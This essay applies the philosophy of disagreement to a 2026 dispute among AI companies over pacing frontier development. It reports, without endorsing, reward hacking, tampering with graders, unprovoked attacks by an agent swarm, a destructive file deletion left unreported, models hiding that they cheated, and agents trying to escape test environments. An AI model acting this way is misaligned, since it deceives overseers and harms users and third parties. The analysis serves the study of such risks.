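# When AI Developers Disagree: Deferring to Superiors, Peers and Inferiors

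## What AI developers disagree about and what deferring means

In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies disagreed in public about whether to slow the development of their most capable systems. Each of these companies is a frontier developer, meaning it can train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, and each had its own opinion of how dangerous that work had become. Philosophers who study the epistemology of disagreement ask what you should believe and do when someone else has considered the same question and reached a different answer. The usual advice is to give more weight to a contrary opinion the better a judge the other party is compared with you, so an expert's should move you more than an equal's, and an equal's more than a beginner's. That advice is hard to apply to AI developers, which differ in competence, compete for the same customers and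 have no agreed way to tell which of them understands the danger best.

### The dispute over slowing down

The dispute began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,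 and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed pacing AI development, which he distinguished from halting it. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei believes that one or two more years of studying today's models, which misbehave in instructive ways, could greatly reduce the risk. He thought the old objection to slowing down, that developers would not know what to do with the extra time, was sound in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or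 pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal. He said at an event on 15 September that safety and monitoring should come before capability, but conceded that competitive pressure might keep AI companies from putting them first, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战：不能先要求别人“放缓研发”* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers had already written in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for developing AI at a deliberate pace.

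Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's best-known voice, had become its chair in August, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the company, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Hassabis thought the details of Amodei's plan needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He had already called in July for a US-led standards body to test frontier models for threats to national security, as TechNews reported in *監管前沿 AI 刻不容緩，Demis Hassabis 籲美國設立獨立標準機構* (2026). Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, told the Financial Times that capability must not run ahead of safety and that Amodei's idea was worth considering. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which relays the interview, also describes an article by two DeepMind researchers, Rohin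 Shah and Anca Dragan, who were worried that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lets people see less of its reasoning. They still thought the industry could go on building stronger models if it designed them to stay transparent.

Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI developer xAI, agreed with Amodei about the pace but was wary of the means. As 정 (2026) described in *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing an industry-funded supervisory body, and Musk did not want a few large companies to use it to set the rules for everyone.

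Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took the other side. He wrote on 15 September that developers already have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models, that is, to make them do what users intend, because people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He added that a developer whose model does harm faces "significant liability" (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026), and that Meta had held back its own agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security without first asking rivals to do the same. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies the chips, similarly regards AI safety as an engineering problem that needs no new law. He argued that companies should pause to fix products they find unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

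The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Zuckerberg also favours independent evaluators and would rather use computing power to serve users than to race towards recursive self-improvement. Huang accepts that a company should stop when it sees a fault. But both reject a common pace for all developers, and the underlying disagreement is over whether each developer, left to its own incentives, will notice danger in time and act on it.

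### Facts, values and interests

Critics attributed the calls for caution to self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own oversight (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). One of them, Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, objected that talk of human extinction distracts from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, warned of regulatory capture, where an industry bends the rules in its own favour. Lobbying figures give the charge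 some support. By 정's account, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2026, about twice as much as a year before, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times its own spending a year before.

The companies replied that Anthropic had been asking for regulation for years and that OpenAI had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But the opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when AI development speeds up, and Meta, one of its main customers, fears that rules made in advance would favour large rivals with closed models. Because both sides have financial interests, pointing them out cannot settle who is right. An interest is a reason to trust a party's judgment less, but what the party believes may still be true.

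A little arithmetic helps to keep the strands apart. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe at the present pace, *q* the chance at a slower pace, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *D* the cost of delay. On a simple reckoning of expected costs, slowing down is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *D*.

Suppose that slowing down would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 3%, and that the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. Slowing down then prevents 2 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay does 1 unit of harm but not if it does 3. Two developers could agree on both percentages and still disagree about whether to slow down, because they weigh the harm from a catastrophe or from delay differently. Delay also has victims. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. A company that slows down also loses revenue,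 while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so what is best for the company may not be best for the public even when everyone agrees on the numbers.

### A claim that can be true or false

"We should slow down" mixes all of this together, but the philosophy of disagreement deals mainly with questions on which there is a fact of the matter. As a first step towards such a question, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) treats a dispute about whether to do something as a dispute about whether the sentence "we should do it" is true. That sentence still contains a value judgment, so the second step is to isolate the factual claim behind the advice. One candidate is that *training the next generation at the present pace carries at least a 5% chance of catastrophe*.

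The 5% figure is an illustration and comes from none of the chief executives. The claim is true or false only if the parties mean the same thing by "catastrophe", say an event that kills a million people, and by "chance", for instance the probability that a careful and competent assessment of all the present evidence would give. In his November essay Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers do. The claim allows for this by specifying the risk of one course of action, continuing "at the present pace". A developer might accept the claim and still not favor slowing down, because they think that a slower pace would be no safer or that delay would sacrifice too much.

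*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) examines whether disputes about AI risk are really about claims of this kind or are disguised disagreements about values. It draws on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which has interviewed many AI researchers and executives. The researchers had language models break each guest's statements about AI into a conclusion and the premises behind it, including unspoken ones. They classified the premises as present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions or values. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity) with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 7,526 had incompatible conclusions. For these, the models identified the premises that conflicted and marked a conflict as a root if it did not merely follow from another.

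| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. Causal beliefs and forecasts together account for about two thirds of the roots of the disagreements, well above the share expected from how often they appear in the arguments. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from one that fails.

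The September dispute looks much the same. Amodei's 6 to 12 months is a forecast, and Zuckerberg's argument that customers and liability will keep developers careful is a causal belief. But the study covers podcast guests, few of whom run AI companies, and it examines the reasons people give in public. Koçak and colleagues note that these need not be the reasons that formed the opinion. Someone swayed by commercial interest will seldom give it as a reason, so the method could hardly detect it. The result supports the narrower conclusion that the arguments people give in public are mostly about matters that one party can judge better than another.

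### Standing and deference

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks rain slightly more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. Two people with credences of 0.6 and 0.9 both expect rain, but their credences differ, so they disagree in the sense that matters here. A developer with a credence of 0.7 in the claim about the next generation of models is 70% confident that the chance of catastrophe is 5% or more, which is different from thinking that catastrophe has a 70% chance.

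*Standing* is how likely one party is to judge a given claim correctly, compared with another party. Evidence, ability, time and bias all affect it. If you would get a question right 80% of the time and a colleague would get it right 90% of the time, the colleague is your *epistemic superior* on that question, and you are the colleague's *epistemic inferior*. If you were about equally likely to get it right, you would be *epistemic peers*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. An amateur thinks Babe Ruth was the greatest baseball player ever, and a sportswriter with several books on the game disagrees. The sportswriter is the amateur's superior on that question. A child who believes that Hell is at the centre of the earth is an adult's inferior on that point. If you and your sister remember different names for the town where the family once spent a holiday, you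 are peers if your memories have proved about equally reliable. Peers need not match in every respect, since one may have a poorer memory but have paid closer attention at the time.

A party's standing depends on the claim in question. The sportswriter has no special authority on where your family spent its holidays, and a developer could be the better judge of how its agents behave in tests but the worse judge of how governments will react to an accident. A *ranking* is a judgment about who is superior, peer or inferior on a claim. Rankings can be wrong; for example, a developer may rank itself above a rival that has higher standing.

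To defer is to let someone else's view take the place of your own, either in what you believe or in what you do. *Deference in belief* means adopting another person's credence, wholly or partly, because of who holds it, as when a visitor asks a regular where to find good coffee and believes the answer. *Deference in action* means letting another person's judgment settle what you do, whatever you believe. In an example from the essay *Deferring*, posted to an online forum in 2022, someone helping a friend cook cuts the carrots the friend's way while still thinking another way is better. The essay advises keeping track of which kind of deference is involved, because people who follow a boss's plan can slip into believing the plan is right when they had only agreed to work on it.

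AI developers can also defer in action without deferring in belief, or the reverse. If a law imposed a common pace, Meta could obey it and still think the danger unlikely. Altman's worry about competition suggests the reverse case, since a developer might come to share a rival's fear and still not slow down. Karpf's objection also concerns action. He is prepared to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but he denies that Amodei should set the pace. A developer can suspend judgment about the danger, but it cannot avoid acting in the meantime. While it is deciding whether to slow down, it has not slowed down, just as a doctor who is deciding between surgery and medication has not yet operated.

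Deference matters most when any one developer can go ahead alone, because the least worried developer then sets the pace, even if all of them mean well. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If that developer is a poor judge of the danger, the caution of better judges will do little good unless the developer defers to them in its actions.

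## What makes one developer better placed than another to judge a question

No single test can tell a developer whether training the next generation at the present pace carries at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. The answer depends on several smaller questions. On one possible route to catastrophe, the next models turn out capable enough to cause one, the developer's safeguards then fail, and nobody outside the company contains the damage. Suppose a developer gives these steps chances of 50%, 40% and 25%, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then

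0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05,

or 5%. A rival that agreed about everything except the safeguards, and gave them a 20% chance of failing, would arrive at 2.5%.

Each step requires different knowledge. The company that trains the most powerful models is probably the best judge of what the next ones will be able to do. Researchers who have spent years breaking safeguards know more about whether a safeguard will hold, and a bank or a health ministry may know more than any developer about containing damage. So a developer can be another's superior on one step and its inferior on the next.

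### Eight factors, applied to a company

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher Bryan Frances's list of eight factors that help determine how likely someone is to answer a question correctly: cognitive ability, evidence, background knowledge, time, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues such as honesty.

These factors describe individual thinkers, so applying them to a company takes care. Thousands of people may work at a frontier developer, but the judgment outsiders attribute to it is usually that of the few executives who decide what to train and when to release it. A company can employ someone who knows the answer and still get it wrong if that person never reaches the executives or fails to persuade them.

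A company's *ability* to judge a question is the skill of the people there who work on that question. A developer with superb engineers may leave the study of dangerous behaviour to a small, junior team, in which case its ability on that subject is only the skill of that team. Some developers may have no such team. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

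*Evidence* includes unreleased models, failed training runs and records of what a company's agents did at work. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for under $50 a run. Before Anthropic made this public, its staff had evidence about the future of hacking that their rivals lacked. But developers can also lack evidence about their own products. The Institute's reviewers noted that no company had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do harm, on the flagship models under review. The Institute also recounts that when Amodei was pressed about the possible role of Anthropic's model in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used it, so the customer had better evidence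 on that question than the developer.

*Background knowledge* is what the staff already know when they come to the evidence. If a model proposes a way to make a virus more contagious, a virologist may be able to tell whether it would work when a machine-learning engineer cannot. *Time* is how long the company has to decide what to do with a model once it exists. OpenAI indicated to the Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so its staff were relying on the model before the results were in. *Distractions* such as product launches, lawsuits and share sales take up the attention of executives who also have to think about catastrophe.

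The most obvious *bias* is the financial interest that critics see on both sides of the September dispute. Recruitment may add another, because people who expect disaster are more likely to join a developer known for caution, and people who think the fear is overblown are more likely to go elsewhere. Employees at each company may then hear mostly from colleagues who agree with them. A company lacks *attentiveness* if it stores every action its agents take but nobody reads the records.

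*Intellectual virtue* shows in how a company treats bad news. The Institute's reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent, and criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group. Employees who expect trouble for raising a concern may keep it to themselves, and the company then judges without that evidence.

Peers need not match on every factor, but Frances lists the factors without weighting them, and nobody knows how much bias would offset a large advantage in evidence. So two observers can agree on every fact about two companies and still disagree about which is better placed to judge a question.

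### Equal in general, unequal in a dispute

Two developers can be peers in two senses, and the difference matters once they disagree. The Encyclopedia uses *likelihood peer* for an epistemic peer in the ordinary sense, someone about as likely as you to be right. The standard for a *conditional peer* is stricter. Suppose you believe a claim and don't yet know what the other person thinks. They are your conditional peer if you think that, if they disagreed, they would be as likely to be right as you.

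Suppose someone is very confident that global warming is happening, and their friend Taylor knows and respects the expert consensus about as well as they do. The two seem equally likely to judge the matter correctly, which makes Taylor a likelihood peer. But this person would say that, if Taylor turned out to deny global warming, the probability of Taylor being wrong would be over 95%, which makes Taylor a conditional inferior.

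This combination is possible because the believer expects such a disagreement to be very rare. Suppose the two friends considered 2,000 claims as well established as global warming, and disagreed on only 20. The believer could be right about 19 of those 20 and still beat Taylor's total score by only 18 in 2,000, or 0.9 of a percentage point, which is close enough to call them equals overall.

In the Encyclopedia's other case, Janice and Danny have taken the same mathematics classes and get nearly the same grades. They have often reached different answers to a homework problem, and they know that Janice was right in 40% of those cases, Danny in 40%, and neither in 20%. When Danny learns that Janice has a different answer to a new problem, he has no reason to favour his own unless something unusual happened this time, such as his having had much longer to work on it. Janice is his likelihood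 peer and conditional peer.

AI developers agree about many things, such as how to train a model and measure its performance. A good general record in the field comes mostly from such questions, so it is little evidence of who tends to be right when developers disagree. A record like Janice and Danny's would be much more useful, but no developer can have one on catastrophe yet, because no catastrophe has happened. A developer that is sure a rival must be wrong about the danger is probably relying, like Taylor's friend, on its confidence in its own view. Taylor's friend can at least point to an expert consensus, but AI experts have none on this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun regards it as effectively zero.

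### Information and judgment

Frances's factors affect what someone knows and how well they reason from it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates the two with the example of a weather forecaster. If you trust her completely, you defer to her *information*, because she has all the facts you have and more, and to her *judgment*, the way she forms opinions from those facts. If she is well informed but dead drunk, her judgment is unreliable. If she is sober and skilled but does not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, her information is incomplete. You should not then adopt her 5% forecast of rain, but you can still use her skill by asking what she would think if she knew about the seeding.

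The philosopher Ned Hall names the two sorts of authority: the *database expert*, who deserves trust for having more information, and the *analyst expert*, who deserves it for being better at working out what information supports. One person can be both, but often they are different people, such as a witness who saw an accident and an engineer who can explain it.

One AI developer can have better information about a question while another has better judgment. Suppose developer A's records show its agents trying to leave their test environment in 3 of every 10,000 runs, and A's managers consider this negligible. Developer B has no such records, but if its researchers saw A's, they would notice that a model carrying out ten million tasks a day would make 3,000 attempts daily at the same rate, and they would want to know whether the attempts were becoming more skilful. Neither developer's present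 opinion is a good guide, because B has not seen the records and A has misjudged what they show. A better guide would be the opinion B would form after reading A's records.

A could learn that opinion by sending B the records, though they may contain trade secrets or embarrass the company. Sharing them would also help show why the two companies disagree. If they moved closer together after reading the same records, they had mostly been working from different information. If they stayed apart, one of them may be reasoning badly, or they may have started from different assumptions. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee would bring the two kinds of expertise together without handing anything to a competitor. The Institute's reviewers found that almost no company currently gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

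Elga calls rating an adviser's judgment "a huge, difficult, and domain-specific matter" and offers no method for doing it. Some published measurements provide a starting point for rating AI developers.

### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, published the latest edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents, and five of the nine companies assessed also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards. Each expert covered the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

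| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
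| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The risk assessment domain covers how thoroughly a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and how far it lets outsiders test them. The current harms domain covers the models' results on safety benchmarks and the company's record of incidents. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The remaining domains are safety frameworks, governance and information sharing.

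The companies are unequal, and their order changes with the subject. Meta is ahead of Alibaba Cloud on risk assessment but behind it on current harms. Anthropic has the best overall grade, but the Institute places OpenAI first on risk assessment because OpenAI tests for a wider range of dangers and works with more outside testers. Small differences in score deserve little weight, since a different panel could easily have ranked Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the opposite order, but the gap between the top three and the bottom three is too large to be explained by the choice of panel.

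These grades are good evidence about some of Frances's factors. A company that looks for dangerous capabilities and invites outsiders to look too will usually have more evidence than one that does neither. But the Institute relies mainly on what companies publish and acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor practice from poor disclosure, so a secretive company that knows a great deal might get an F.

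Some of the grades also depend on a company's willingness to act. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier commitments to pause development, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated this as the main finding. A company that drops such a pledge may have judged the danger correctly but concluded that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

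The Index has another weakness as a guide to whether the worried developers are the better judges. One of its indicators is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The Institute also faults Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI. These are reasonable things to grade if the danger is real, but the developers disagree about whether it is. A sceptic such as Zuckerberg could fairly say that part of the grade rewards companies for agreeing with the examiners. This objection applies much less to the indicators on testing and outside review.

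### Cheating rates and capability rankings

The security company Gray Swan evaluates AI models rather than the companies' policies. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the program that scores its work, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

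OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and models from these two companies had the seven lowest rates, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Grok 4.7, from Musk's company, cheated in 50.9% of runs. Rates for Google DeepMind's models varied widely, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of all. The ranking of the companies therefore depends partly on which of their models are compared.

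The results also depend on the test. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in December, but in July its agents had attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, which was the year's best-known case of cheating.

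A low cheating rate is some evidence that a developer knows how to train well-behaved models, which is relevant to whether safeguards will hold. But the rate measures the model's behaviour, and standing depends on how accurate the developer's beliefs are. A developer could remove a bad habit by trial and error and understand very little about why it arose. The test is also too small to detect rare behaviour, and a catastrophe might come from something an agent does once in ten million tasks. If a model never cheated in 1,000 independent runs, the result would rule out, with 95% confidence, only cheating rates above about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 runs without cheating is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

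Capability rankings are a different kind of evidence. The Arena leaderboard ranks models by the votes of users who compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which. A high place shows that a developer can build models people like, and it suggests that its staff will be among the first to see what more powerful systems do. This gives the staff better information but does not make them good at interpreting it, and users voting on answers to everyday questions are not assessing anyone's views on catastrophe. Skill in building models does not guarantee careful practice either. The Future of Life Institute used the April 2026 leaderboard to help choose which companies to grade, along with their investment in new frontier systems and their region. It selected them largely for their work at the frontier, yet their overall safety scores range from 0.33 to 2.66.

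Measuring developers' accuracy about catastrophic risk directly would require collecting their forecasts and comparing them with what happened. Safety grades, cheating rates and capability rankings are only indirect evidence. They bear on what might make a developer accurate, just as a doctor's training and equipment bear on the quality of her diagnoses.

### What AI experts know about AI safety

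Field's survey suggests that people skilled at building AI often lack an understanding of its dangers. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 answered, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference or were doctoral students in the subject. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field asked how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it.

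| Concept | Share unfamiliar with it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |

*Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. Both ideas are central to the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous, yet most of these experts hardly knew the terms. This is a little less surprising given that more than 40% were also unfamiliar with the two harder concepts from machine learning, which was most of the experts' own field. People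 can also grasp an idea without knowing its name, and 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

Respondents who knew less about safety tended to worry less. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey cannot establish this, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Some of the links were also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

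The sample has further limits. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Few respondents worked in industry, and Field did not single out frontier developers, whose staff may know more about safety than the average academic. The survey is therefore poor evidence about what people at OpenAI or Meta know. It does show that an accomplished AI researcher can lack background knowledge about AI risk. It also found that the safety researchers in the sample knew less than the others about the more difficult parts of machine learning.

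### Why there is no single order

These inequalities make it hard to put developers in a single ranking from best judge to worst. Imagine three companies. The *fast leader* has the most powerful models and releases them after little testing. The *safety specialist* has somewhat weaker models and a large team that studies how models misbehave. The *mass-market company* has the weakest models, but it has billions of users and long experience of fighting fraud and abuse. They might rank as follows on four questions that bear on the danger.

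| Question | Fast leader | Safety specialist | Mass-market company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the next models be able to do? | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Will safeguards hold when people try to break them? | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| How will the public use and misuse a new model? | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| How will governments react to an accident? | No clear lead | No clear lead | No clear lead |

On the first three questions, the fast leader outranks the safety specialist twice, the safety specialist outranks the mass-market company twice, and the mass-market company outranks the fast leader twice, so counting wins does not identify a best judge overall. Someone estimating the three-step route to catastrophe would do best to ask the fast leader how capable the next models will be and the safety specialist whether the safeguards will fail. To estimate the chance that anyone contains the damage, they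 could ask the mass-market company how people will behave, but they would have to look outside the industry for a good judge of governments.

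## Disagreeing with a peer, or with a developer of unknown standing

Two developers can be peers on one question even though no single ranking fits the whole industry. Suppose a cautious developer has a credence of 0.7 that training the next generation of models at the present pace carries at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. A more relaxed rival has a credence of 0.3, and each company thinks the other is about as good a judge as itself. On the *equal weight view*, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as its own, so both should become much less sure. On the *steadfast view*, each may reasonably keep its credence. Philosophers have mostly argued about this using everyday disputes where little money is at stake and the answer is easy to check.

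### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines that he and four friends finish a restaurant meal and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. He does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each share is $43. One friend does the same and becomes highly confident that it is $45. The two have done this many times and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks he should now lower his confidence in $43 and raise his confidence in $45 until the two are about equal. The friends compromise on how confident to be in each answer, which does not mean believing that the share is $44. Both may be certain that $44 is wrong.

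The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the equal weight view into three claims. The first, *Defeat*, is that a peer's disagreement gives you a reason to think you are mistaken. Your friend's answer of $45 is such a reason, even if the right answer is $43. The second, *Equal Weight*, is that this reason is just as strong as the reason your own opinion gives you to think you are right. The third, *Independence*, is that your reasons for discounting a peer's opinion must not come from the disagreement itself. You could discount your friend's answer if she had drunk more than you, but not on the grounds that the share is $43 and she must therefore be wrong.

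Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, states Independence more exactly. When you assess someone's belief about a claim to decide whether to change your own, you should not rely on the reasoning behind your initial belief. Without some such rule, a beginner could dismiss a whole field of experts because they disagree with him. The cautious developer may therefore discount its rival's 0.3 if the rival ran no tests for dangerous capabilities or spent only two days on the question, but it may not use its own finding that the danger is high as a reason to do so.

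Christensen compares disagreeing with a peer to taking part in a drug trial. You solve an algebra problem knowing there is a 50% chance that you have swallowed a pill that impairs your algebra without your noticing. However clear your solution seems, you should trust it less than usual, because a bad solution would seem just as clear if you had taken the pill. Similarly, a peer's disagreement is a sign that your reasoning may have gone wrong, and you cannot remove that doubt by repeating the same reasoning.

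Disputes about AI can't be settled by arithmetic, but Christensen gives the same advice for forecasts. Suppose two meteorologists have the same data, know the same models and have equally good records, but must use judgment to apply the models. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks each should still move towards the other's estimate. AI developers are less able to tell whether they are peers than these forecasters, who can compare their records.

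Even if two developers who disagree could both be reasonable, one that asks its staff and customers to accept the burdens of a slowdown needs a better reason than that the 0.7 estimate is its own. Christensen gives the example of two doctors who have studied the same patient. One doctor gives theory A, which is simpler, a 65% chance of being true, and his colleague gives 65% to theory B, which fits the data better. The treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. It seems wrong for him to tell her that her opinion has just as much support as his and then prescribe the painful treatment because he happens to favour A. He should either think she has misjudged the evidence or move his estimate towards hers.

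### Elga's rule

Elga states the equal weight view most carefully. When you find that someone disagrees with you, your credence that you are right should equal your *prior conditional probability* that you would be right. "Prior" means setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question and what you know of the other person's answer. It need not refer to an earlier time, so a developer that made up its mind years before its rival existed can still ask which of them it would expect to be right, setting aside its own analysis. "Conditional" means taking into account the circumstances in which you came to disagree.

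Suppose you know that your friend cannot think straight in hot weather. You would have said in advance that, if the two of you disagreed on a hot day, there was an 80% chance she would be wrong. When you do disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong. Elga's rule therefore covers superiors and inferiors as well as peers. By "peer" he means a conditional peer.

The rule also explains why you need not take every answer seriously. If you calculate your share of a modest dinner as $28 and your friend calculates it as $280, her answer will seem insane. You can dismiss it because you would have expected in advance to be right in a dispute like that. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has been right in about half of such disputes in the past, you should be only 50% confident that you are right. Disputes about AI are often like this second case.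 Yampolskiy and LeCun may each find the other's estimate absurd, so that reaction alone is no reason to favour either estimate.

Elga has to restrict what counts as a circumstance. How long each company studied the question, how sure it was and how much computing power it had for tests can all count. The full chain of argument can't, because assessing it would mean thinking through the disputed question again, and the prior judgment has to be made without doing that.

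### The chance that you are right

For a yes-or-no question, you can use a formula to calculate how much to trust your own answer. Let *a* be your accuracy, the chance that you answer correctly, and let *b* be the other party's accuracy. Assume that yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand, that each party is as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no, and that your errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one party doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.8. There are four possible outcomes.

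| | Other right | Other wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| You wrong | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

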